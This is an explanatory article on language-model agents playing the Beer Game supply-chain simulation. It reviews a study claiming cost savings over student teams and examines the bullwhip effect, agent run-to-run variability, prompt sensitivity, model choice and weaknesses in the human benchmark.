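# Language-model agents against people in simulated supply chains and markets: lower costs and unstable results

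## The Beer Game and the agents that play it

A supply chain is the line of firms that goods pass through on their way from a factory to a customer. Each week, every firm has to decide how much to order from the next firm up the line. Researchers have begun to let language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, make this decision in simulations. A language model used this way is called an agent, because it repeatedly reads the state of the simulation and chooses an action without a person's approval. The question is whether agents that run every position in a supply chain do better than people in the same positions, and whether they do so consistently.

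In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Their best set-up had average costs up to 80% lower than those of student teams. But runs (complete plays of the game) with identical set-ups ended very differently, and the differences grew along the chain and over time. They call this pattern agent bullwhip, after the bullwhip effect, a much older problem in supply chains run by people. The Beer Game reproduces that older effect in about an hour and a half.

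### The rules

The Beer Game has four stages: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on upstream to the factory, which brews the beer. Each week, each stage decides only how many cases to order or, at the factory, to brew. The players cannot talk to each other. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the other players see only the orders from the stage they supply.

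Each stage pays 0.50 a week for every case it holds in stock and 1.00 a week for every backorder, meaning a case it owes but cannot yet ship. The team tries to minimize the total cost across all four stages, so each stage should hold some stock but not much.

What makes this hard is the lead time, the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. In the version that Long and colleagues give their retailer agent, an order takes one week to reach the wholesaler and the beer takes two more weeks to come back. Three weeks is the minimum; if the wholesaler has run out, the retailer waits longer. (They label the students' game "2-2-2 lead times", which does not obviously match, and anyone repeating the comparison would want to settle that first.)

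Customer demand changes only once, rising from four cases a week to eight after the fourth week. No player knows this in advance.

### An agent's week

An ordinary computer program stores the stock, backorders and shipments of every stage. Each week it writes each stage's figures into a text prompt and sends it to that stage's language model, which returns an order quantity. The program passes the order upstream, moves the deliveries along, ships what the stage can ship, and charges the week's costs. Suppose a stage has 3 cases in stock, receives 4, already owes 2 and gets a new order for 8. It owes 10, ships 7, and carries 3 backorders into the next week at a cost of 3.00. The next week's prompt contains the new figures. Four stages over 25 weeks make 100 decisions in a run, and each decision changes the figures used in later ones.

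Long and colleagues print the retailer's short prompt in full. It assigns the model the role of retailer, tells it to minimise its total supply chain costs, and states the two costs and the two delays. It then lists the week's inventory and backlog, the incoming order from customers, the last order placed and the last delivery received. The answer must end with the order quantity in a fixed format that the program can read. The template also has optional slots, including ones for a budget, a forecast and the "pipeline", which is beer on order that has not arrived.

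That last slot matters because a model cannot work out how much beer is coming from the fixed lines alone. Those lines show only one past order, but with a three-week delay, several are usually on their way.

infotheorylab's *The GenAI Beer Distribution Game Simulator* is a public version that anyone can run in a browser. It has the same arrangement of one language model per stage, and the user can change the delays and costs or let all four stages see customer demand.

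### How four extra cases become sixty-four

The textbook way to play starts from a quantity called the inventory position:

inventory position = stock + goods on order − backorders

A stage that follows the order-up-to rule sets a target for this position and orders enough each week to reach it. Goods on order count toward the position because they will arrive without further action.

Suppose a retailer normally ends the week's sales with 12 cases in stock and 8 on order, a position of 20. Its target is 24, so it orders 4. In week 5 customers want 8 cases instead of 4. The retailer receives 4, sells 8 and has 8 left. With 8 on order, its position is 16, so it orders 8. It orders 8 again in week 6 and every week after. Stock falls to zero by week 7 and stays there, but no customer waits. The retailer's orders to the wholesaler exactly match customer demand, so a fixed target produces no amplification.

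Few retailers would keep the target at 24 cases, though. That number covered four weeks of sales at the old rate (three weeks of waiting and one week until the next order) plus 8 to spare. Sales have now doubled and may stay that way. Suppose a cautious retailer moves its forecast only a quarter of the way towards the latest figure, from 4 to 5 cases a week. The target becomes four times 5 plus 8, or 28. The position is still 16, so the retailer orders 12.

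Customers asked for four more cases than before, but the retailer's order to the wholesaler rose by eight. The wholesaler cannot know that part of this increase is a one-off top-up of the retailer's stock. If it follows the same rule from the same starting point, its forecast rises from 4 to 6, its target rises from 24 to 32, and it orders 20. The table shows the orders at each stage up the chain, rounded to whole cases.

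| Week | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer orders | 4 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 24 |
| Factory brews | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 68 |

In week 8 the factory starts producing 68 cases, 64 more than usual, although customers are buying only 8. The increase has doubled at every stage. This growth in order swings from each stage to the next one upstream is called the bullwhip effect. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, the name comes from Procter & Gamble, whose executives noticed the effect in orders for Pampers. Babies used diapers at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied surprisingly widely, and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more.

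### What people do

Sterman (1987) found that real players are often careless, unlike those in the worked example. He reported this in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, the working paper behind a 1989 article in *Management Science*. He collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 whose hand-written records were accurate enough to analyse. The 44 players in those games were MIT students and business executives. Each put in a dollar, and the team with the lowest costs won the pot. Every stage began with 12 cases, and demand rose from four to eight in week 5. Sterman told players the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody could run down their stock for the finish.

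The average team's costs came to $2,028. Sterman judged the best possible play too complex to calculate, so he compared the teams with a simulation of a simple ordering rule that used the same limited information as the players. Its costs came to $204. The tenfold gap is only a rough measure of how badly people played. He chose the rule's settings by testing them on the game itself, an advantage no player had. However, the games he discarded tended to be slightly more expensive than the ones he kept.

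The highest weekly order grew at each stage up the chain, averaging 15 cases at the retailer, 19 at the wholesaler, 27 at the distributor and 32 at the factory. The variance of orders (the average squared distance from the mean) rose from 13 at the retailer to 72 at the factory. The stages first ran out of beer, and their backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases. Then the late deliveries arrived all at once, and stocks overshot to an average peak of 40. Customer demand changed only once, in week 5, but the chain was still unstable five months later.

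Sterman's explanation is that players neglect goods they have ordered but not yet received. He compares them to a diner who is still hungry and so orders another meal each time the waiter passes, until dinners cover the table.

In a variant of the worked example, the retailer ignores beer already on order and tries to hold 12 cases in stock. Each week it orders what customers bought plus whatever is missing from the shelf, and the wholesaler always delivers in full. From week 5 on, the retailer orders 12, 16, 20, 16 and 8 cases, because the shelf looks empty while the beer is still on its way. When the beer arrives, stock climbs to 32 cases and the retailer orders nothing for four weeks. The shelf then empties and the cycle repeats, even though demand changed only once.

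To test whether players really behaved like this, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

Here stock is net of backorders, and orders cannot fall below zero. The player tries to close a share α of any gap in one week and takes into account a share β of the goods on order. In his simulations, setting both to 1 worked best. The players' β averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 took more than two-thirds of the goods on order into account. The formula accounted for 71% of the variation in orders on average, which is a lot for such a simple rule, but this does not prove that players reasoned in these terms.

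Two factories in the sample show the difference. One had a β of 0 and an α of 0.65, so it ordered about two-thirds of the missing beer three weeks in a row before any of it arrived. Its orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69. The other counted the whole pipeline and closed about a third of the gap each week. Its distributor's orders were much more erratic, reaching 50 cases, but the factory's own orders varied less than the ones it received.

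When asked afterwards to sketch customer demand, most players drew a wave that peaked somewhere between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Some refused to believe the real pattern when they saw it. Players who blame the customers have little reason to change how they order. However, Fu and Gonzalez found in two later experiments that performance in the Beer Game improved significantly with repeated practice.

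### Error or good sense

A rival explanation of the bullwhip effect doesn't depend on anyone making mistakes. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) begins with the conditions under which the effect disappears: past demand plays no part in forecasts, supply is unlimited and arrives after a fixed delay, there is no extra charge for placing an order, and the price never changes. The best policy is then to order up to a fixed target, so each order equals the last period's demand. If any one of these conditions is dropped, a perfectly rational stage has a reason to amplify changes in demand.

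If demand is drifting, the stage updates its forecast, as the retailer did in the table. When a manufacturer rations scarce supplies in proportion to orders, each retailer inflates its order to get a larger share. When every order carries a fixed cost, firms order in batches, often at the same time as each other. Lee and colleagues mention manufacturers who receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. When prices fluctuate, buyers stock up at low prices and then stop buying for a while.

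For forecasting they derive the size of the effect. Let demand in each period depend partly on the period before,

$$D_t = d + \rho D_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where d is a constant, ρ (between 0 and 1) is the strength of the carry-over and u is random noise with variance σ². If the lead time is ν periods, a retailer that minimises its costs places orders z with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \mathrm{Var}(D) + \frac{2\rho\,(1-\rho^{\nu+1})(1-\rho^{\nu+2})}{(1+\rho)(1-\rho)^2}\,\sigma^2.$$

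The added term is always positive, and it grows with the lead time. With ρ at one half, the variance of orders is 1.75 times that of demand with no lead time, and about 2.8 times with a lead time of three periods. The derivation assumes that a retailer can return surplus stock for free, which Beer Game players cannot do. Lee and colleagues show that the assumption matters little when demand is steady enough that negative orders would be rare.

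Of the four causes Lee and colleagues identify, only forecasting applies much to the Beer Game. Prices are constant, there is no charge per order, and the factory can brew any amount for its single line of customers. They therefore suggest that the players in Sterman's experiment may have been reacting sensibly to demand they knew nothing about, although from their own experience with the game they agree that neglecting orders already in the pipeline also contributes.

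Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this by removing the operational causes and telling every player how demand was distributed, so that nobody had reason to infer a trend from an order. The bullwhip effect persisted. Rational forecasting therefore cannot fully explain the effect in people, and players' neglect of orders in the pipeline, which Sterman identified, remains the best candidate for at least part of the rest.

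The two accounts imply different remedies. Training players should help if the problem is neglect, but it does little if they are already forecasting sensibly from poor information. For that case, Lee and colleagues recommend giving upstream firms the retailer's sales figures and shortening the lead time. Both kinds of remedy have counterparts for agents.

### Measuring how much runs differ

The bullwhip effect concerns swings within one run. Checking whether agents do well every time requires comparing total costs across many runs, and three simple measures are enough for this.

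Suppose three runs of one set-up cost 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and three runs of another cost 400, 1,000 and 1,600. The mean, which is the sum divided by the number of runs, is 1,000 for both. The standard deviation measures how far runs typically fall from the mean. It is calculated by squaring each run's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by the number of runs minus one, and taking the square root. It is 100 for the first set-up and 600 for the second.

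Standard deviations are hard to compare between a cheap set-up and an expensive one. Runs that cost 90, 100 and 110 have a standard deviation of only 10, but they vary as much in proportion to their mean as the first set-up above. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, corrects for this difference in scale. It is 10% for both of those set-ups and 60% for the erratic one.

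Long and colleagues ran the game 30 times, for 25 weeks each, with Qwen-3 4B, a small language model, in all four positions and no extra help. They report a mean cost of 1,585 and a standard deviation of 406, or a coefficient of variation of 26%. The most expensive run cost 2,847, almost 80% more than a firm that budgeted for the mean would have set aside. They list this figure as well because it can't be worked out from the mean and the coefficient of variation.

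## How much agents cut simulated costs, and what the savings depend on

The comparison with students uses a shorter game of 20 weeks. Student teams at Georgia Tech had average costs of 3,207, though a few games with very high costs raised that average. Long and colleagues had agents play the same game 30 times in each set-up, with the same language model in all four positions.

Without help, agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ran up more than twice the students' costs. Agents on its 2025 successor, GPT-5 mini, and on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, also from 2025, had costs about a third lower than the students'. Agents on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family had the lowest costs, 77% below the students'. Long and colleagues then added both a central program that sent every agent that week's customer purchases and a budget cap that blocked orders an agent could not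 pay for.

| Players | Average cost without help | Compared with students | Average cost, best combined set-up | Compared with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student teams | 3,207 | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | +121% | | |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | −33% | 1,596 | −50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | −35% | 1,063 | −67% |
| Qwen model | 728 | −77% | 652 | −80% |

### Why the headline figure rose from 67% to 80%

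*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, a December 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, reported that agents cut costs by up to 67%. The first version of their paper has the same figure, but the revised version has 80%. The figure rose because the team added the Qwen model, which had lower costs than Llama 4 Maverick, the best model in the first version. Llama's result and the students' average did not change.

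Almost all of the 80% comes from that choice of model. Without help, the Qwen agents' costs were already 2,479 lower than the students'. Shared sales figures and a budget cap together saved only another 76, bringing the total to 2,555. With Llama 4 Maverick, the same help accounts for nearly half of the saving. Long and colleagues describe their best set-up as one with "optimized prompts, data-sharing rules, and guardrails", which could lead readers to credit those features for a result that the Qwen agents nearly reached without them.

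Both headline figures are also the best of many results. The 80% figure comes from the lowest average among more than twenty set-ups, and picking the lowest of many noisy averages exaggerates the result a little. But the gap between the Qwen agents and the rest is far too wide to be explained by this kind of luck.

### Choosing the model

Long and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than anything else a firm can adjust. They rely mainly on two comparisons between an older model and a newer one from the same company. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Replacing Llama 3.3 70B, whose agents cost 11,743, with Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82%. (They also write that the older models' costs were an order of magnitude above those of human teams. By their own averages, the two older models cost 2.2 and 3.7 times as much as the students.)

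In the magazine article, Long and colleagues suggest that this is because the newer models often applied the order-up-to rule, while the older ones often could not give a coherent rationale for their orders. That would explain a lot, since a stage that follows the rule with a steady target doesn't amplify demand. But the article does not count how often each model followed the rule, and a model's stated reasons for an order are not always what produced it.

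*LLM based agents in supply chain games* (2026) reports experiments with agents from several model families, in which adding a more capable model to a group of agents running on Llama could improve both the group's stability and its combined performance. A real supply chain would probably look more like this mixture than like the chains of Long and colleagues, because independent firms would each choose their own model.

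One entry in the 20-week results looks like a mistake. Long and colleagues list the same average cost, 7,093, for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, a later OpenAI model. Two different models are very unlikely to have identical averages over 30 erratic runs. The figure probably belongs to GPT-4o mini, because Long and colleagues also report a standard deviation with it. If so, the true cost of GPT-4.1 mini is unknown.

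A small outside test also suggests that the two models differ. The analyst Warren Hearnes ran one game with each of three OpenAI models and described the results in a reply to Simchi-Levi's *Can GenAI agents manage a supply chain?* (2025), a forum post announcing the public simulator. He reported that results improved from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 mini, and improved less from there to GPT-5 mini. One game per model is weak evidence when identical runs vary so much, and he had switched on information sharing. GPT-5 mini took about five minutes per game, while the other two took 15 to 20 seconds.

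### Telling the agents what customers buy

In the ordinary game, only the retailer knows what customers buy. To change this, Long and colleagues added an orchestrator, a central program that has data on the whole chain and passes selected information to the agents but makes no decisions for them. In the simplest version, it passes on the current week's customer demand. In 1997, Lee and colleagues recommended sharing the same information in human supply chains.

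The worked example in the previous section, in which the factory ended up brewing 68 cases a week, shows why this should help. Suppose every stage keeps the same ordering rule but bases its forecast on what customers buy instead of the orders it receives. The wholesaler still has to replace the 12 cases the retailer orders, but it no longer raises its forecast because of them. The largest weekly orders are then 12 cases at the retailer, 15 at the wholesaler, 17 at the distributor and 19 at the factory. Orders still grow from stage to stage because every stage tops up its stock, but the increase no longer doubles each time.

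Agents benefited too. Long and colleagues report lower costs for every model they tested with current demand:

- GPT-4o mini: from 7,093 to 4,383, or 38% less
- Llama 4 Maverick: from 2,080 to 1,559, or 25% less
- GPT-5 mini: from 2,142 to 1,765, or 18% less

The smallest of these savings, GPT-5 mini's 377, could be due to chance. The model's runs without help had a standard deviation of 906, so an average over 30 of them is typically off by about 165 (906 divided by the square root of 30). If its runs with shared demand vary as much, the difference between the two averages is typically off by about 234, and the saving is less than twice that. Llama 4 Maverick's saving is just over twice its typical error, and GPT-4o mini's is almost twelve times its typical error. All the models changed in the same direction, which is some evidence that the savings are not just chance.

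The savings from sharing demand information also overlap with those from the budget cap. For GPT-5 mini agents that already had a cap, sharing current demand lowered the average cost by only 12, from 1,608 to 1,596. For Llama 4 Maverick agents with a cap, it lowered the cost by 172. A firm that already limits spending would therefore probably save less than the full 18% or 25% by sharing its sales figures.

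### When more information helps less

In a second version, the orchestrator gave the agents five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied. With this information, GPT-4o mini's average cost fell by 69%, from 7,093 to 2,171. That is 32% below the students' average and almost the same as the 2,142 that GPT-5 mini reached without help.

Stronger models did worse when given the history and analysis than when given only current demand. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracted the models. They report no average costs for stronger models in this set-up, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was or whether it exceeded ordinary variation between runs.

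The single jump in customer demand may be another reason. In week 6, a five-week history reads 4, 4, 4, 8, 8 and has a standard deviation of about 2. By week 9 the history contains only eights, and the standard deviation is zero. A model that applies textbook inventory theory would hold extra stock while demand looks volatile, then try to reduce it a few weeks later. The analysis would therefore lead it to overorder, when the only useful information was that customers now buy eight cases a week. Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could check it against the agents' weekly orders.

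Long and colleagues also gave agents figures on the inventory position and on goods already ordered. This information usually helps people, but it did little for the agents and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that newer models follow the order-up-to rule, which requires knowing how much is on order. Long and colleagues give no numbers or breakdown by model for this result, so it could apply mainly to the weaker models.

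### Rewording the goal

Long and colleagues also replaced the prompt's goal of minimising total supply chain costs with the more specific goal of minimising the weighted average of backlog and holding costs.

If the weights are the holding and backorder charges in the prompt, these goals are the same, because the weighted average is just a stage's total cost divided by the number of weeks. The same orders minimise both, so any change in the agents' orders must come from the wording.

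| Model | Original goal | Reworded goal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 3,956 | −44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7,093 | 4,734 | −33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,758 | −15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 2,620 | +22% |
| Qwen model | 728 | 1,236 | +70% |

GPT-4o mini clearly gained from the new wording. The 33% figure for GPT-4.1 mini is doubtful because it is calculated from the suspicious 7,093. Long and colleagues call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but their own averages do not support this. The rise in GPT-5 mini's costs is only about twice the typical error, so it may be partly chance. But the Qwen agents' costs rose by 70%, which is unlikely to be chance unless their runs varied far more in this game than in the 25-week one.

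One possible explanation is that the new wording mentions the backlog first. This may lead a weak model to account for a cost it was neglecting, while a model that already balanced the two costs may give backorders too much weight and order more. The best agents in the comparison lost much of their advantage when the wording changed, even though the task stayed the same. A firm would have to test its exact prompt with its exact model, and test again when it replaced either.

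### Models that break the rules

Some models failed at a more basic level. In the paper, Long and colleagues write that Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, violated basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. In the magazine article, they describe the same failure as not giving decisions in the required format. The difference affects how to fix the problem, because a program can detect an unreadable answer and ask again, whereas a readable order that breaks the rules suggests that the model has misunderstood the game.

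It is also unclear whether a case is a single decision or a whole game. A 20-week game has 80 decisions, so if the models failed at a quarter of them, almost every game would have included a failure. If a case is a whole game, about three-quarters of the games may have gone well.

The prompt may have contributed to the failures. It contains an instruction to start the response with the order quantity in a fixed format and add nothing after it, followed by an example of how the response should end. A response that gives reasoning before the order matches the example but breaks the instruction. If the program reads the order from the first line, it may reject a sensible decision.

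DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, but it did not follow instructions reliably. Long and colleagues therefore advise firms to look for both reasoning and instruction-following when they choose a model.

### Is it reasoning that lowers the cost?

Long and colleagues say that the choice of model matters most, and they attribute the differences between models to reasoning ability. They sort their models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones. Their results support the claim about model choice much better than the claim about reasoning.

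Long and colleagues' sorting of the models is questionable. They list Llama 4 Maverick as a reasoning model, but Meta released it as a general model that answers directly. They also call it smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Maverick has about 400 billion, and the "17B" in its full name refers only to those active at any one time. Its success may therefore reflect its size or better training data.

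It is also unclear which model performed best. In the paper's text it is Qwen-3 4B, a 2025 model that can work with or without a reasoning phase, but in the detailed cost table it is Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older and smaller model without one. The paper's fourth version still contains both names. If the name in the table is right, GPT-5 mini is the only one of the three successful models that is a reasoning model in the usual sense, and the agents with the lowest simulated costs ran on a model that answers directly.

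The 25-week runs suggest that the newer Qwen model is the more likely one to have played the 20-week game. Long and colleagues consistently name Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week runs, and it again had the lowest costs of the untrained models, averaging 1,585 compared with 3,927 for GPT-5 mini and 4,026 for Llama 4 Maverick. This is not proof, and even if the same model played both games, we can't tell from its name whether its reasoning phase was on in the 20-week game.

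Those longer runs also make the savings less certain. When the game went from 20 weeks to 25, the Qwen agents' average cost more than doubled, from 728 to 1,585, and the cost of the other two nearly doubled. If the games were otherwise identical, the Qwen agents spent about 36 a week over the first 20 weeks and about 171 a week over the last five. Either the settings differed in some other way or costs were climbing steeply when the shorter game stopped. If costs were climbing, the 80% saving might have been smaller in a longer game, but it is unknown whether students' costs would have climbed as fast.

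Even with correct labels, comparing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini could not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the newer model also had different training data and a year of other improvements. The prompt also puts GPT-4o mini at a disadvantage. It requires the answer to begin with the order quantity, so a model without a separate reasoning phase cannot calculate first. GPT-4o mini might have done better if it could have written out its calculations before giving the order. A fair test would use one model and one answer format, and switch only the reasoning phase on and off.

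The sizes of the cost differences don't fit a simple division into two groups either. Simulated costs were 3.3 times as high with GPT-4o mini as with GPT-5 mini, a difference Long and colleagues attribute to reasoning. But costs with GPT-5 mini were 2.9 times as high as with the Qwen model, which they place in the same group as GPT-5 mini. By most other measures, GPT-5 mini is much stronger than the Qwen model.

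Good results in the Beer Game may not require much reasoning. In the worked example, every stage starts with 12 cases in stock and there is a three-week delay. If each stage simply passes on the order it receives, the chain never amplifies changes in demand. Each stage's stock falls from 12 cases to zero after demand rises, and no customer waits. Over 20 weeks, the four stages together would pay 156 in holding costs and nothing for backorders. This figure is not directly comparable with the agents' 652, because the starting stock and delays in the students' game may have made low costs harder to achieve. But the example shows that a model that habitually repeats the last order it saw could beat one that tries to plan ahead. The Qwen agents' low costs could come from such a habit, which could be checked in their order records.

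A much newer model has done badly in the game. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, a web page by the company happily.ai, describes a 32-week game in which Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, handed each stage's decisions to a separate sub-agent. The agents ran up 2.6 times the costs of human teams, and the factory's worst order was ten times real demand. A company's account of what appears to be a single game is weak evidence of how Claude Opus 4.8 would do on average. But the bullwhip effect still occurred, even though the model is far more capable than any that Long and colleagues tested.

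## How strong the human benchmark is

Every saving over people described so far uses the same baseline, the average cost of 3,207 that student teams at Georgia Tech ran up in 20 weeks. Long and colleagues conclude from this comparison that agents can exceed the proficiency of "human experts", but the people were students playing a classroom game. Agents can look good next to weak players, so it matters who the students were and how they reached that average.

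### Two classes at Georgia Tech

The paper's main text describes 12 cohorts with more than 100 students, who played over three years. But the cost table in its appendix lists 12 results from only two dates: five from a class of 50 students in April 2025 and seven from a class of 60 in April 2024. A "cohort" therefore seems to be a single team, and all the human data come from two sessions.

Long and colleagues report teams of four to eight students, but 50 students in five teams is ten per team. If no team had more than eight players, the two classes formed at least 15 teams, and at least three results are missing from the table. Alternatively, the teams may have been larger than stated, with several students sharing each position.

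Long and colleagues also do not say whether the students played for a prize, had played before, or knew when the game would end. Any of these could change the costs. A team with nothing to win has little reason to keep trying once its backlog grows large, and a team that knows which week is the last can run down its stock before then.

### Do students play like managers?

Long and colleagues anticipate the objection that students are not supply chain managers. They answer that a substantial body of research has found comparable results for both groups in the Beer Game, citing three studies.

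The most relevant of the three is by Croson and Donohue, whose main players were business undergraduates at the University of Minnesota. As a check, they also ran an informal game with five teams of logistics professionals at a trade association's monthly meeting. These players were unpaid, and many already knew the game. Croson and Donohue discarded the team with the worst results because its distributor and factory had colluded. In the other four teams, 15 of the 16 professionals gave too little weight to beer already on order, as had all 44 students in the same game.

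The professionals made the same mistake, but their orders swung much less. The variance of orders grew 5.4-fold from the retailer to the factory among the students, but only 2.3-fold among the professionals. The professionals' knowledge of the game may explain this as well as their jobs do, and with four teams the difference could be partly luck. Croson and Donohue compared the two groups' orders but not their costs, which Long and colleagues use as their benchmark.

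The other two citations give less support. Ancarani, Di Mauro and D'Urso (2016), in *Measuring overconfidence in inventory management decisions*, recruited graduate students in operations management and purchasing professionals, so they could have compared the two groups. But the finding they present in their abstract is that overconfidence may make professionals less careful with inventory and raise their costs. Even if the two groups had performed alike, the result might not apply to the Georgia Tech students, because these graduate students already knew about supply chains and Long and colleagues do not say how much the Georgia Tech students knew. Machuca and Barajas (2004), in *The impact of electronic data interchange on reducing bullwhip effect*, used a web-based simulator to measure what firms gain by exchanging data electronically. Their abstract does not mention a comparison of students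 with managers.

Better support comes from a study that Long and colleagues do not cite. In *Lessons from a long-term Beer Game dataset played by natural resource managers* (published in a journal as *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students*), Turner, Goodman and colleagues analysed ten years of games, most of them played at a Texas institute that trains ranch managers. Most players there had several years of professional experience in farming or conservation. A smaller group of teams came from South Dakota State University and consisted mainly of honours students. The managers did at least as badly as typical Beer Game players, and often worse. When surplus stock piled up, younger players adapted more readily than older players and cut their orders further.

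Ranching differs from warehouse planning, and age and occupation are hard to separate in these data. Still, managers new to the game do not seem to have much advantage over students. Long and colleagues' defence is therefore more plausible than their citations make it look, but it only covers beginners. A planner who has made the same kind of decision every week for years has had far more practice than a student in a first game. Fu and Gonzalez found that people improve with repeated play. Wu and Katok (2006), in *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, found that order variability fell significantly in a setting where players began with hands-on experience, but they varied communication as well as training, so practice may not explain the whole drop.

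### An average that few teams resemble

The 20-week average covers eleven teams, whose costs, rounded to whole numbers, were, from lowest to highest: 696, 854, 868, 1,050, 1,091, 1,735, 2,025, 4,733, 6,259, 7,183 and 8,785. Seven teams kept their costs near or below 2,000, and the other four lost control of theirs. Those four account for 76% of the total cost. No team's cost was within 1,000 of the average.

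The median team's result is 1,735, little more than half the mean. The table compares the agents' averages with both figures and shows how many of the eleven student teams had lower costs than the agents.

| Agents | Average cost | Against students' mean | Against students' median | Student teams with lower costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no help | 2,142 | −33% | +23% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, no help | 2,080 | −35% | +20% | 7 |
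| Qwen model, no help | 728 | −77% | −58% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, best set-up | 1,596 | −50% | −8% | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, best set-up | 1,063 | −67% | −39% | 4 |
| Qwen model, best set-up | 652 | −80% | −62% | 0 |

Without help, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick beat the students' mean, but most student teams beat the two models' averages. Only the Qwen agents are clearly ahead on both measures, though the best student team, at 695.50, did slightly better than the average Qwen run without help.

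This comparison is incomplete because it sets the agents' means against the students' median. A few expensive runs could have raised the agents' means too, and Long and colleagues do not publish the agents' medians. A median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so GPT-5 mini's median is between 1,236 and 3,048 and could be above or below the students' median of 1,735.

The right figure depends on the claim. The mean is the better guide to what a firm would spend, because a firm has to pay for its disasters, and an agent that avoids them deserves credit for its lower cost. The claim that agents outperform skilled people needs a comparison with people who played competently, and four teams that played poorly account for most of the students' mean cost.

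The mean is also very imprecise. The eleven results have a standard deviation of 2,976, so an average of eleven such teams is typically off by about 900. GPT-5 mini's lead over the students without help is 1,065, only slightly more than that error, so a different pair of classes could have erased it. The Qwen agents' lead of 2,479 is almost three times the typical error, which makes it much harder to attribute to luck.

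### The results that Long and colleagues dropped

A twelfth team, from the 2025 class, had costs of 208,920. Long and colleagues mark this as an anomaly and leave it out of the mean. Including it would raise the students' mean from 3,207 to about 20,350 and the best agents' saving from 80% to 97%. The median would rise only from 1,735 to 1,880.

There are good reasons to drop the result of 208,920. Over 20 weeks, it averages 10,446 a week. At 0.50 per case per week, the chain would have needed to hold about 20,900 cases in an average week, in a game where customers buy 144 cases in total. A typing error or a joke is a more likely cause than bad judgment. But typing errors happen in real firms too, and Long and colleagues give no rule for what counts as an anomaly. Sterman, by contrast, explained that he discarded games because their records contained errors.

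The treatment of a second team is harder to defend. That team, from 2024, had costs of 6,258.50 by week 20 and 79,878.50 by week 25. Long and colleagues include it in the 20-week average but drop it from the 25-week one. Dropping it from both would lower the students' 20-week mean to 2,902 and their median to 1,413. Keeping it in both would raise the 25-week mean to about 16,760.

That 25-week mean also doesn't match the six remaining results, which are 1,582.50, 2,201, 3,317.50, 3,738.50, 11,840.50 and 14,755. Their mean is 6,239, but Long and colleagues print 6,739. The error could be in the mean or in one of the six results, which would have to be about 3,000 too low. The median of the six printed results is 3,528.

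These six student teams' costs rose about as steeply after week 20 as the agents' did. The teams' average went from 2,903 at week 20 to 6,239 at week 25, a factor of 2.1, while the Qwen agents' average rose by a factor of 2.2. The Qwen agents' saving without help is therefore about the same in the longer game, at 75% of the corrected mean. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, with averages of 3,927 and 4,026, are again well below the students' mean and above their median.

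### Differences between teams and differences between runs

The coefficient of variation is 93% across the eleven student teams and 26% across 30 runs of the Qwen agents in the 25-week game. Long and colleagues show human teams and agents together in a chart that gives coefficients of variation, from which a reader could easily conclude that agents are more than three times as consistent as people.

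The two percentages measure different things. The 30 Qwen runs used one model with one prompt, so they differ only because the model does not always give the same answer. The student teams had different members, some presumably more careful, better at arithmetic or more interested than others. Their 93% combines these differences with whatever variation a single team would show if it played again. To isolate that variation, researchers would need one team to replay the game with no memory of the first attempt.

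The spread between models is a closer match for the spread between teams. If we exclude GPT-4.1 mini, whose listed cost is doubtful, the remaining five models' average costs without help range from 728 to 11,743, with a coefficient of variation of 97%. The cost of a model picked at random from these five would be about as hard to predict as that of a randomly picked student team.

A firm that has already chosen its planners or its model needs to know how much results vary from run to run with that choice. This variation is known for the agents, but the Georgia Tech data can't show it for people.

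### What a fairer human benchmark would need

Long and colleagues write that agents and people operated under identical conditions. This can be true only of the set-ups without help, because the best set-ups added shared sales figures and a budget cap, which the students did not have. The difference hardly matters for the Qwen agents, but Llama 4 Maverick's saving falls from 67% to 35% when the comparison is like for like.

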